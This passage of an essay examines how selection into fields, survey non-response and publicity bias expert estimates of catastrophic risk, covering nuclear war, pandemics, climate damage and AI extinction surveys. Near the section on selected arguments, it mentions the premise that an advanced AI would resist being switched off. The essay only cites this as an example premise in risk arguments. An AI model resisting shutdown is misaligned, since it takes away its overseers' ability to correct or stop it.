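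Lugar had no comparison group, so his survey can't show whether people outside the field would have answered differently. Williams and colleagues describe an earlier study that had one. In 1997, eleven nuclear specialists gave a median probability of 29% that nuclear weapons would be used in combat within 50 years, and 23 people who followed current affairs but had no special training gave 30%. Both groups were very small, but their answers give no sign that specialists were more worried than outsiders.

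The two panels of specialists, by contrast, differed considerably. If the risk is constant, 29% in 50 years is about 0.7% a year, while Lugar's median of 20% in ten years is about 2.2%. The attacks of 11 September 2001 came between the two surveys, and 79% of Lugar's respondents thought that terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out a nuclear attack. The increase may therefore have been a reaction to events, though Lugar's choice of respondents could also have contributed. Some people may also raise their estimates too little for longer periods, which would make the annual risk in a 50-year forecast look smaller.

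### Bird flu

In the mid-2000s, health authorities feared that H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed many of the people it infected, would start to spread easily between people. Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues questioned 19 medical experts and 17 experts from related non-medical fields at a meeting about pandemic influenza for *Expert judgments of pandemic influenza risks* (2006). The medical experts gave a median probability of about 15% that the virus would spread efficiently between people within three years. The non-medical experts thought this was more likely.

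No such outbreak had occurred by the end of the three years. A flu pandemic did begin in 2009, but a different virus, H1N1, caused it. The less specialised group's estimate was therefore further from the outcome, and it erred towards alarm. This is only modest evidence, because the absence of an outbreak favours an estimate of 15% over one of 50% by a factor of just 1.7.

The medical experts were worried too. They saw almost no chance that adequate vaccines or antiviral drugs would be available if the virus began to spread. In Carnegie Mellon Today, Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who worked on the survey, took their estimates to suggest that "this is a bigger risk than anything else we are facing". Both groups put their greatest hope in better surveillance, even though they disagreed about the probability.

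Neither group was a representative sample of its profession, because everyone surveyed was attending a meeting about a flu pandemic. Doctors might attend simply because influenza was part of their job, while the non-medical experts may more often have come because the danger interested them, which could explain some of their greater concern.

### Epidemics caused by people

Specialists and forecasters may disagree less about biological risk. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records on general questions. It asked them for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put this at 0.3%. The experts' median rose to 1.5% when they were asked to suppose that large language models, the kind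 of AI behind chatbots, had acquired certain advanced capabilities.

That is a fivefold increase among the same people, as large as the gap between specialists and superforecasters on nuclear war. Researchers who compare two groups therefore need to know what each assumes about future technology. If only one group expects rapid progress in AI, the two groups' estimates could differ widely even if they agree completely about biology.

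*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases and expert judgment in a simple model. It estimates that certain advances in AI might raise the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.1% to 0.6%. Specialists and forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median ranges, all with high uncertainty. But reviewers who have just read an estimate may stay close to it, so their similar answers are weaker evidence of agreement than similar estimates made independently would be.

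The Forecasting Research Institute later asked specialists and superforecasters to predict the result of a randomised trial of whether AI models helped people with laboratory work. Most overestimated the help, and the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts in biosecurity and virology, according to the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. After seeing the result, most respondents slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, and the estimates moved noticeably closer together. But respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, so it's unclear how much of the convergence came from the evidence and how much from a reluctance to stand out.

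In the tournament that Karger and colleagues held in 2022, superforecasters and specialists gave nearly the same estimates for natural epidemics. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters gave lower estimates than specialists on most biological questions, but a slightly higher one for a catastrophe caused by a natural pathogen (1% against 0.85%). The difference is too small to mean much, but one would expect estimates to agree better where there is more evidence, and people have long records of natural epidemics and almost none of engineered ones.

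### Who is the specialist on climate damage?

Nordhaus (1994), in *Expert opinion on climate change*, interviewed 19 social and natural scientists about how much global warming would harm the economy. Their estimates varied enormously, and the biggest difference between disciplines was that natural scientists expected far more damage than mainstream economists did. Each discipline had so few respondents that replacing two or three of them could have changed its average considerably.

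It is unclear which of these groups should count as outsiders. Economic damage depends both on what warming does to rainfall, sea level and ecosystems, which natural scientists study, and on how well farms, cities and industries adapt, which economists study. The outsiders in Nordhaus's survey were more worried than the specialists if economists are the specialists on economic damage, but less worried if natural scientists are.

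*Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) attributes part of the error in economists' estimates to their treatment of tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which a part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, undergoes a large change that may be hard to reverse. It points out that the estimates typically assume the world will not cross such thresholds before 2100, although climate scientists had warned that it could cross several. Nordhaus cited the paper containing that warning as a reason for leaving tipping points out, so reading the same paper is evidently not enough to make the two professions agree.

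Later work has not settled the matter. The Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank at New York University, surveyed economists who had published on climate change in leading journals since 1994. This is a much better sampling frame than a list of 19 people. But the institute compared the economists with the general public, so its survey does not test the divide that Nordhaus found.

The choice of experts can matter even when a published estimate comes from a model. Howard and Sylvan (2016) note that the US government based its official estimate of the harm from carbon emissions on three models developed by four economists. The economist Robert Pindyck had objected that such models rely too much on their makers' opinions and do not capture the wider consensus of experts. He proposed averaging the views of many experts instead. Howard and Sylvan preferred to keep the models and set their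 most uncertain values with a survey of experts, which would also draw on a larger group than the four economists.

### A conference on global catastrophe

In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) report an informal survey of participants at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford, who gave their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The median estimate for human extinction from any cause was 19%. Sandberg and Bostrom advise treating the results with caution and don't state how many people answered. They also excluded blank answers when calculating the medians, but some participants may have left a blank to mean zero, which would make the published medians too high.

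On nuclear war, the participants in the conference on catastrophes roughly agreed with the specialists of 2024, which suggests that people who attend such a conference don't exaggerate every catastrophe. The participants gave a 30% chance of nuclear wars killing at least a million people by 2100 and a 10% chance of their killing at least a billion, or about 0.4% and 0.1% a year. The specialists gave a 5% chance of 10 million deaths by 2045, or about 0.24% a year, which is between the two.

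The high figure for extinction came largely from technologies that did not yet exist. Participants gave a median of 5% each to superintelligent AI and to weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical construction of machines molecule by molecule. They gave nuclear war 1%. They also thought a disaster caused by AI was much more likely to end in extinction than a nuclear war was. Their estimate for extinction by AI was half their estimate for AI killing a million people, while for nuclear war it was one-thirtieth.

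The list of dangers may have raised these numbers too. Two of its eight categories concerned nanotechnology, one for weapons and one for accidents. Sandberg and Bostrom mention unpacking bias, the tendency to give something a higher total probability when a question divides it into parts. The organisers of such a survey can therefore affect the result both by attracting certain people and by choosing which dangers to list separately.

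### Higher or lower than the specialists?

The table shows the comparisons in which one group was clearly less specialised than the other. It omits the climate survey because each profession in it specialised in part of the question.

| Year | Event | Specialists | Less specialised group | That group's estimate was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | People who follow current affairs: 30% | About the same |
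| 2006 | H5N1 spreads efficiently between people within three years | About 15% | Experts in related non-medical fields | Higher |
| 2022 | Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 0.85% | Superforecasters: 1% | About the same |
| 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 | 5% | Superforecasters: 1% | Lower |
| 2024 | Same | 5% | Public: 10% | Higher |

The less specialised groups have little in common except that they are not specialists. Superforecasters earned their title on short-range questions, which may have taught them to expect things to continue as they are. The public in the nuclear survey had responded to advertisements aimed at people interested in the news, which covers wars far more than peace. The non-medical flu experts had chosen to attend a meeting about a pandemic.

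AI estimates vary in the same way, from the Harvard audience's high figure to the Greek association's low one. Finding outsiders who are less worried than specialists doesn't confirm that the specialists exaggerate a danger, because other outsiders may well be more worried. In 2024, a government could have obtained an estimate of 1% for a nuclear catastrophe from superforecasters or 10% from the public. Either way, it could truthfully have said that it asked people with no career in nuclear policy.

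## How does selection change an estimate?

Selection can raise a group's estimate severalfold without anyone in the group changing their mind. If the typical person puts a risk at 1%, and worried people are more likely than others to take up work on it, the typical specialist may put it at 3% or even 9%. Selection in the other direction can lower an estimate just as much. Selection can occur at each stage as people enter a field, stay in it, receive an invitation to a survey, answer it and get quoted, because those who drop out may hold different views from those who go on.

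### Entering a field and staying in it

According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, people who expect fast progress in AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and researchers who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to specialise in AGI. ("Optimistic" here means expecting AI soon, whether or not one expects it to go well.) Experts will therefore tend to give earlier dates than random people would if they became equally well informed.

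To judge the size of the effect, AI Impacts used a collection of public predictions compiled by MIRI. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. People outside both fields expected it several decades later still, although the collection included only six statements from them since 2000. AI Impacts concludes that the selection bias is probably no larger than these gaps, since expertise or wishful thinking could explain part of them. But it accepts that expertise could make predictions either earlier or later. If knowing the technical obstacles makes researchers more cautious, the selection bias must be larger than the gap, because it also has to offset that caution.

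Most of the selection bias should be in the smaller group's average view, because a few thousand optimists can dominate AGI research while their absence hardly changes the average view of everyone else.

The same reasoning applies to estimates of danger, since people who already fear a technology are more likely to take up work on its risks. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this to philosophy, where most specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists but it would be a mistake to infer that most philosophers are.

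Selection can happen again when people decide whether to stay in a field. A safety researcher who becomes convinced that the risk is negligible has little reason to continue, and an AI developer who becomes convinced that it is 50% may resign. A survey of current safety researchers and AI developers would miss the people who left for these reasons.

### How much entry can shift the median

We can use a simple model to see how large the effect of entry can be. Suppose that the log-odds people assign to a catastrophe are normally distributed with mean m and variance s², and that a person with log-odds x enters the field with a probability proportional to exp(b·x). Here b measures how strongly entry depends on the estimate. If b is 0.5, someone whose odds are ten times another person's is about three times as likely to enter.

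The number of entrants at each value of x is the number of people there multiplied by their chance of entering, so it is proportional to

exp(−(x − m)² / 2s²) × exp(b·x)

Completing the square in the exponent turns this into

exp(−(x − m − b·s²)² / 2s²) × a constant

This is also a normal distribution with the same variance, but selection has raised its mean from m to m + b·s².

If a population's median estimate is 1% (−4.60 in log-odds) and s is 1.5, the middle half of people give estimates between about 0.4% and 2.7%. With b = 0.5, the shift is 0.5 × 1.5², or 1.125, which raises the entrants' median to −3.47, or 3.0%. With b = 1, the entrants' median is 8.7%. The table gives their median for other values.

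| b | Effect of ten times the odds on the chance of entry | s = 1 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | About a third as likely | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 0 | None | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | About three times as likely | 1.6% | 3.0% | 6.9% |
| 1 | Ten times as likely | 2.7% | 8.7% | 36% |

The shift grows with the square of s, so selection changes an estimate most where people disagree most. Real disagreements can be wider than any in the table. Among the nuclear specialists Williams and colleagues surveyed, the middle half of estimates ran from 1% to 18.5%, which corresponds to an s of about 2.3.

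The row for b = −0.5 could describe people who go into building a technology because they think it safe. If s is 1.5, their median estimate is 0.3%, while the median for people who enter risk research with b = 0.5 is 3.0%. The medians differ by a factor of nine, although both professions recruited from the same population and nobody in either has reasoned badly.

The effects of successive filters compound. Suppose that a person who gives catastrophe ten times the odds that another person does is 3.2 times as likely to enter a field, 1.6 times as likely to stay, 1.6 times as likely to receive an invitation and 1.3 times as likely to answer it. These factors multiply to about ten, so the combined b is 1 and the median rises from 1% to 8.7%, even though three of the four filters are weak.

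A surveyor also can't detect this kind of selection from the answers alone, because the respondents' estimates form an ordinary bell curve with the same spread as the population's.

The model assumes that entry is rare, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and exp(b·x) grows without limit. In the example with b = 1, no more than about 0.8% of the population can enter for the formula to hold for everyone with an estimate of up to 80%. The model also assumes that the chance of entry keeps rising with the estimate. If someone at 60% is no more likely to enter than someone at 10%, the shift will be smaller. Finally, the model treats people's estimates as fixed before they enter, so it leaves out anything they learn on the job.

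AI researchers gave a median of 5% in 2023, while the people working on long-term AI risk in Bensinger's survey gave 30% to a broader question. Subject to the caveats above, if s is 2, selection with b of about 0.5 is enough to turn 5% into 30%. This means that people who put the odds of catastrophe ten times higher than others do would have to be only about three times as likely to take up the work, which is easy to believe. Selection could therefore explain the whole gap, but so could the difference in wording or better knowledge of the arguments among people who work on AI risk.

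### Invitations and answers

Selection begins when surveyors choose whom to invite, before anyone can decline. Of the surveys that AI Impacts had recorded, 80% were addressed to AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those were for AGI researchers in particular. An average over all these surveys would give heavy weight to people who chose the field because they expected it to succeed.

The people invited then decide whether to answer, and they are more likely to do so when the topic interests them. *The presentation of a web survey nonresponse and measurement error* describes an argument by the survey researcher Robert Groves and his colleagues that this interest is especially likely to cause bias, because it is often correlated with the views the survey is meant to measure.

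Groves and colleagues tested how a survey's stated topic affects whether bird-watchers respond. They presented a questionnaire to some people as a survey on birds and bird-watching, and to others as a survey on the design of shopping malls. Flygare and Hedlin report in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias* that the shopping-mall version had a response rate about 14 percentage points higher. But the bird version drew a larger share of bird-watchers, by about 8 points among people who received two dollars for taking part and by more among those who were not paid. An invitation to a survey on "existential risk from AI" may similarly attract people who worry about it.

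The statistician Jelke Bethlehem derived a formula for the resulting error in the mean. Call a person's chance of answering a particular survey their response propensity. Then, approximately,

bias of the mean = covariance of response propensity and answer ÷ average response propensity

The covariance is positive if people who would give higher answers are also more likely to respond, and zero if the two are unrelated.

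Suppose that 20% of a profession are worried and put the risk at 30% on average, and that 25% of them respond to a survey. The other 80% put the risk at 4% on average, and 12.5% of them respond. The overall response rate is 15%. The true mean is 9.2%, but the survey mean is 12.7% because the worried fifth of the profession supplies a third of the answers. The formula gives the same bias of 3.5 percentage points, which is the covariance of 0.0052 divided by 0.15.

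A higher response rate does not necessarily make the estimate more accurate. If reminders doubled both groups' response rates, to 50% and 25%, the observed mean would still be 12.7%. If they doubled only the worried group's rate, the overall response rate would rise to 20% and the observed mean to 17%.

This agrees with what survey researchers have found in practice. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies in which the non-response rate had very little correlation with the size of the bias. It also describes a comparison of two Pew polls, one with a 25% response rate and a more thorough one with a 50% response rate. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 items and differed by 4 to 8 percentage points on the other seven.

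Flygare and Hedlin could measure the bias directly because they asked people about their incomes and already had the true figures. In the Swedish town of Solna, 41% of the people they wrote to responded, and the respondents' average income was about 9% higher than that of the whole sample. In a university psychology department, 28% responded, yet their average salary was almost identical to that of the people who didn't. The department had 82 members, so this could be luck.

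Non-response can bias average estimates of catastrophe more than average incomes. For a given correlation between responding and the answer, and a given variation in people's willingness to respond, the relative bias is proportional to the standard deviation of the answers divided by their mean. That ratio was about 0.6 for incomes in Solna. It is 1.8 for the five respondents in the earlier example, one of whom said 90%, so the same pattern of non-response would produce about three times the relative bias.

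Surveyors often try to correct for uneven response by weighting, which means giving more weight to answers from groups that responded too little. This works if the people who responded in each group resemble those who didn't. The National Research Council gives volunteering as an example where they differ. Americans who do volunteer work are more likely to answer surveys than other people of the same age, sex and education, so surveys exaggerate the amount of volunteering and weighting can't correct it. Weighting a survey of AI researchers by country or seniority would fail in the same way if worried researchers were more likely to answer than others of the same country and rank.

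### What 15% of people can tell us about the rest

The bias formula requires the response propensity of everyone in the population, including those who never answered, which surveyors don't normally know. The economist Charles Manski therefore begins with no assumptions at all about the missing answers. His method, as Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, sets it out, treats the population as a mixture. If 15% of those invited respond, the share of all of them who put the risk at 5% or less is

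0.15 × (share of respondents at 5% or less) + 0.85 × (share of non-respondents at 5% or less)

The survey measures the share of respondents whose estimate is 5% or less. Among the 85% of invitees who didn't respond, that share could be anything from none to all. If half the respondents are at 5% or less, the share for everyone invited is somewhere between 7.5% and 92.5%. The range is always 85 percentage points wide, because its width equals the proportion of answers that are missing.

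The median could be at any probability from 0 to 1. Whatever threshold replaces 5%, the lower end of the range can't be above 15% and the upper end can't be below 85%, so the range always includes 50%. If all the non-respondents thought the risk was 99%, the median would be 99%, whatever the respondents had said. In the example with an observed mean of 12.7%, the true mean could be anywhere from 1.9% to 86.9%. Inviting ten times as many people would not narrow these ranges, because it would add non-respondents as well as respondents.

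Survey answers limit where the median for everyone invited can lie only if more than half of them respond. At a response rate of 60%, that median must lie between the 17th and 83rd percentiles of the respondents' answers, whatever the others would have answered. Lugar's survey of nuclear specialists had a high enough response rate (64%) to set such limits, but Müller and Bostrom's (31%), Etzioni's (41%) and Field's (10%) did not. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls these limits worst-case bounds.

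Many statisticians find worst-case ranges too pessimistic to be useful. William Cochran and two colleagues proposed a similar calculation in 1954, but by 1977 Cochran thought the errors it allowed were too large to be helpful. Still, ruling out even an implausible case, such as every AI researcher who ignored a questionnaire thinking catastrophe is certain, requires an assumption about people who didn't answer. The worst-case range shows how much of a precise result comes from that assumption.

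The usual assumption is that answers are "missing at random", meaning that non-respondents would have answered like respondents. This turns the range back into a single number, but Manski considers it rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. A weaker assumption can still be useful. For example, if a surveyor assumes only that non-respondents are at least as likely as respondents to fall below any given threshold, the respondents' median is an upper limit on the median for everyone invited, but there is still no lower limit.

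### Being quoted

Some people's views reach the public more easily than others'. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* suggests that one reason is that people tend to state beliefs they think others don't hold. For example, "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", which probably doesn't reflect what most people believe. This tendency favours extreme predictions, both early and late. But someone who expects human-level AI within ten years also has more reason to write about its consequences than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers probably prefer the more worrying book.

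People who compile predictions can add to the bias by recording only one side of a disagreement. MIRI's collection counted as a prediction the inventor Ray Kurzweil's bet that a computer would pass the Turing test, a test of human-like conversation, by 2029. It did not count Mitchell Kapor's opposing bet that none would. AI Impacts gives an example in which the bias arises without anyone making a mistake. Ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 mention it and the others have no reason to, so a reader of all ten books finds only the earlier dates.

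AI Impacts found that public statements gave somewhat earlier dates for human-level AI than surveys did, by less than a decade at a very rough estimate. This difference was much smaller than the gaps it found between fields. Stuart Armstrong, writing on LessWrong on behalf of his colleague Kaj Sotala, found the same pattern in older data. The experts in Michie's 1973 poll expected human-level AI later than the experts who had published predictions on their own initiative. Armstrong called this a single data point, and the published predictions came from many different years.

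AI Impacts expects surveys to suffer less from these effects because answering takes little effort and is usually anonymous, and because people mostly decide whether to take part before they see the questions. The bird-watching experiment weakens the last reason, because the title alone changed who answered, even though people had not seen the questions.

It is less clear which way publicity pushes estimates of risk. Alarming numbers make better headlines, but people may hesitate to put their names to them. In the discussion of Bensinger's *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a commenter suggested that publicity and attribution might favour lower estimates, which would help explain why anonymous respondents gave such high ones. The commenter also suggested that respondents might have raised their answers because they knew Bensinger was worried. Correcting for who responded would not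 remove that effect, because it would change the answers themselves.

The Harvard estimates went through most of these filters. The audience chose to come, only about half completed both surveys, and Kestin and Soares emphasized the answers from after the talk. The abstract of *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the post-talk median, 70%, as its first result, so a journalist who takes one number from the abstract will probably take that one.

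### When selection is not bias

Selection does not by itself make a group's estimate wrong. Suppose everyone starts at 1%, and a few people then learn of a finding that is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Their odds should rise tenfold, which takes their estimate to 9.2%. If they go into risk research as a result, the field's median will be 9.2%, close to the 8.7% that selection alone produced in the model with b = 1. An analyst who corrected for who enters the field would bring the estimate back to about 1% and so ignore the finding.

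Temperament and sound evidence probably both play a part in real fields. Suppose that people's log-odds have two independent parts, one from each source, and that each part accounts for half the variance. With b = 1, temperament causes only half the shift, and the right correction lowers the entrants' figure from 8.7% to 3.0%. But the split is hard to determine, because a worried temperament and an alarming finding lead to the same number. AI Impacts had this difficulty with its two-decade gap. It thought a selection bias was likely, but could not rule out that AGI researchers simply knew more.

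Selection can also make a field's evidence one-sided when each piece of it is sound. If people who happen to see alarming findings enter the field and people who happen to see reassuring ones go elsewhere, the field will hold mostly alarming evidence, even though each member may have drawn the right conclusion from what they saw. The people who hold the missing evidence won't be considered specialists.

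### Selected arguments

Selection affects arguments as well as respondents. If a hundred people look for reasons to fear a technology, ten look for reasons not to, and each finds one decent argument, someone reading the literature will find ten times as many arguments for fear as against it. That ratio reflects only how many people were looking on each side. The imbalance can also favour reassurance, for instance when an industry employs most of the people who write about its safety.

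Defenders of the arguments for AI risk reply that readers can check an argument's premises and steps, and that a valid step remains valid whatever its author's motives. With a bare estimate of 20%, readers can only assess the person who gave it. Every widely repeated claim has been selected in some way, so selection alone is no reason to give up on judging it. When both sides have had committed advocates for decades, a suspicious reader can usually find the best objections with a little more searching. AI Impacts similarly concedes that selection biases forecasts only to the extent that they rest on personal judgement rather than on a procedure others can verify.

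This is a good reply where logic or data can settle the matter. But arguments about catastrophe often depend on premises such as the claim that an advanced AI would resist being switched off. Readers can follow the reasoning from such a premise, but they must rely on their own judgement or a specialist's to decide how probable it is, and the specialist has been through the filters described above. Readers also cannot check an objection that nobody has written down. People who find a danger absurd seldom spend a year on a careful rebuttal, so a reader could correctly judge every published argument for the danger to be reasonable and still end up too worried.

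## How can a survey find out whether its respondents are typical?

Surveyors can rule out several ways in which their respondents might be unusual, but they can't show that the respondents are typical without answers from the people who didn't reply. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, 15% of those invited replied, and their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%. The surveyors' checks make it hard to believe that a minority of very worried researchers produced that figure. But worried researchers may still have been slightly more likely to reply, and that could have been enough to change the median.

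AI Impacts has since published a new survey with a median of 10%, so the 2023 figure is out of date. The tests that were possible in 2023 still show what to check in the new one.

### Recruiting the respondents

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, tried to invite everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues (five conferences and a journal). They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 92% of them. 18,459 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people answered at least one question. Because the surveyors used a list of authors, they did not pick the experts themselves, and nobody could join through a friend's recommendation.

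To test whether payment would raise the response rate, they first wrote to two pilot groups of about 1,000 people each, offering one group $50, or a donation of the same value, and the other nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so they extended the offer to everyone. The survey took a median of 16 minutes, so $50 was a reason to take part even for someone with no interest in AI risk.

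The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention danger. A stated topic can change who answers, as the bird-watching experiment showed. But the emails linked to earlier surveys and named the surveyors' institutions, so a curious recipient could have guessed more. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who has led all the surveys, reports that invitations with different logos and affiliations drew similar response rates.

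Grace and colleagues also assigned many questions at random, which kept the survey short and let them measure the effect of wording, which checks on who responded would not reveal. Two random groups of respondents should hold the same views on average, so a large difference between their answers must come from the questions. Some respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to outperform humans at every task, and their combined forecast was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years.

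### The estimates in 2023

Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction and, separately, a question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Question (shortened) | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
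| How likely is human inability to control AI to cause the same? | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| How likely is AI to cause the same within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| If such machines exist, how likely is an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction? | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The mean for the last question was 9%, well below the 16.2% for the first. The last question had the same format as Müller and Bostrom's, so 9% is the better figure to compare with their results. It is also close to the 8% from the most-cited authors.

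Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from losing control can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet its median estimate was twice as high, at 10% rather than 5%. The difference is smaller than it looks, because people tend to answer in round numbers. The share of respondents who answered at least 10% was 51% for losing control and 47% for AI overall, and crossing the halfway mark was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

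### Did people leave when they saw the questions?

About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, so few researchers could have quit because they found talk of extinction absurd, leaving the worried ones to finish. Only about a quarter of the respondents answered the question about the next 100 years, because the rest had received one of the other two versions of it. Some readers mistook this for people giving up.

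AI Impacts also worked out a worst case, in which the 5% who left early were the least concerned of all and the least concerned 5% of the remainder skipped the question. The true median would then be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%.

Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They saw at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction, so most of them probably left for reasons unrelated to it. But in the extreme case, if all 492 had answered zero on the question about an extremely bad outcome, the share of respondents giving a probability of at least 5% would have fallen from 58% to 49%, and the median would have fallen just below 5%.

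AI Impacts also argues that the low drop-out rate suggests few researchers stayed away because they guessed the survey's topic. If many had, others would probably have left when they found out what it was about. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because people who had started the survey could expect a $50 reward after only a few more minutes, whereas people who ignored the email had not spent any time on it.

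### Did some groups answer less often than others?

A surveyor can compare people who responded with people who didn't, without cooperation from those who declined, if enough about them is public. Grace and colleagues took random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't, and looked up each person's sex, region, employer, citations and the year they started a PhD.

Most groups responded at similar rates, but a few responded less often. Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people working in industry were 61% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate, and people with a first degree from Asia responded at 84% of it.

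Uneven response rates bias a survey's results only if the groups also give different answers. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. But they made up only about one in ten of the people surveyed, so correcting their share would move any percentage in the results by at most about four points, even if every woman disagreed with every man. Industry and academic respondents gave the same median probability of extinction, 5%. Seniority also made little difference. Among respondents with over 1,000 citations, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents.

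Region matters more, and it counts against the suspicion that the survey exaggerates the danger. Respondents educated in Asia gave a median probability of extinction of 10%, compared with 5% for those educated in Europe and North America. Respondents educated in Asia were about 39% of those who answered the question on timing. If they responded at 84% of the average rate, they should have been about 46%, and correcting for this would raise the overall estimate slightly.

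These comparisons can detect a bias that is related to sex, seniority or region, but they can't detect one that depends directly on opinion, and weighting can't correct it.

### Were the respondents unusually interested in AI risk?

People who work on AI safety were probably more likely to take part. According to AI Impacts, they often know about the survey, and a few wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited. To see how much this mattered, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", the option for people with a particular interest in the subject.

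This group is too small to account for the median. Even if everyone in it gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, removing them would lower the share of respondents at 5% or more from 58% to 53%, so the median would still be at least 5%.

AI Impacts ran a stronger test by looking only at people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines, meaning that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median for extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5%. Fear of such machines is unlikely to be why these people spent a quarter of an hour on a survey, so this is good evidence that committed worriers did not create the 5% figure.

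But the respondents who had thought little about the subject also chose to reply. A researcher who had ignored the subject because it seemed ridiculous may have deleted an email about "the future of AI progress", while an equally uninformed colleague who felt vaguely uneasy opened it. These respondents may therefore be more worried than others who had thought just as little about the subject but didn't reply.

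Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a higher median of 9%. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the concern may have come first, as it may have in Field's survey. (One table in their paper shows a much wider gap: 71% of those who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome over 10%, against 34% of those who had thought less. That can't be right if, as the next table has it, the median for people who had thought more was 5%.)

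Respondents' answers to other questions do not suggest that they were campaigners. 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. 39% said they would feel most optimistic about humanity's future if progress were faster than today's, and 35% if it were slower.

### How much selection would change the result?

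Researchers can calculate how strong response bias would have to be to change a survey's result, even if they can't prove that there is none. In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If the true share among everyone invited was only 50%, researchers at or above 5% must have responded at a rate of about 17% and the others at about 13%. A gap of that size would put the true median on the edge of falling below 5%, and none of the checks above could detect it.

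Even a large bias would leave many worried researchers. If researchers who put the risk at 5% or more had been three times as likely to respond as the others, about 31% of everyone invited would put it that high. Without assuming anything about the people who didn't reply, about 1,560 researchers gave at least 5%, or 8% of those with working addresses. This disproves the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, which Grace gives as one of her reasons for running the survey.

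Outright refusal by sceptics is also a limited threat to the survey's results. AI Impacts knows of a few people who avoided the survey because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up about 10% of non-respondents. Grace thinks that figure unlikely. Even if it were correct, and if all of these people would have answered zero and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share giving at least 5% would fall only from 58% to 53%.

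A survey's results can also be compared with those of surveys by other researchers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, who wrote to authors from two of the same conferences and got answers from 20% of them. Those respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 2%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. The difference could come from who responded or from the other questions in the survey, so the 5% figure may be off by more than a percentage point or two.

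### Asking the people who didn't answer

The most direct test is to choose some non-respondents at random and press them to reply. Müller and Bostrom tried this after their 2012–13 survey, and three of the 28 people they pressed answered.

We can learn very little from three answers. If a fifth of non-respondents held some extreme view, there would still be about an even chance that none of the three did. People who give in to a personal appeal may also differ from the 25 who still refused.

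A surveyor might learn more for the same effort by inviting fewer people. If 60% of a random sample of 2,000 researchers replied, the survey would have only 1,200 answers, fewer than half as many as AI Impacts received in 2023. But it would reveal more about the typical researcher, because more than half of those invited would have answered. Getting 60% of busy, well-paid people to reply is difficult. AI Impacts has experimented with the size of its payments, and its response rate has stayed far below 60%.

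Payment can also help measure the bias. A surveyor can offer money to one of two similar groups and, if that group responds more, compare the two groups' answers. Similar estimates would suggest that the extra respondents thought like the others, while a lower estimate in the paid group would suggest that the unpaid survey had attracted more worried people. The groups need to be large, because with 1,000 invitations in each, as in the 2023 pilot, only a big difference would stand out from chance.

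### A larger survey from London

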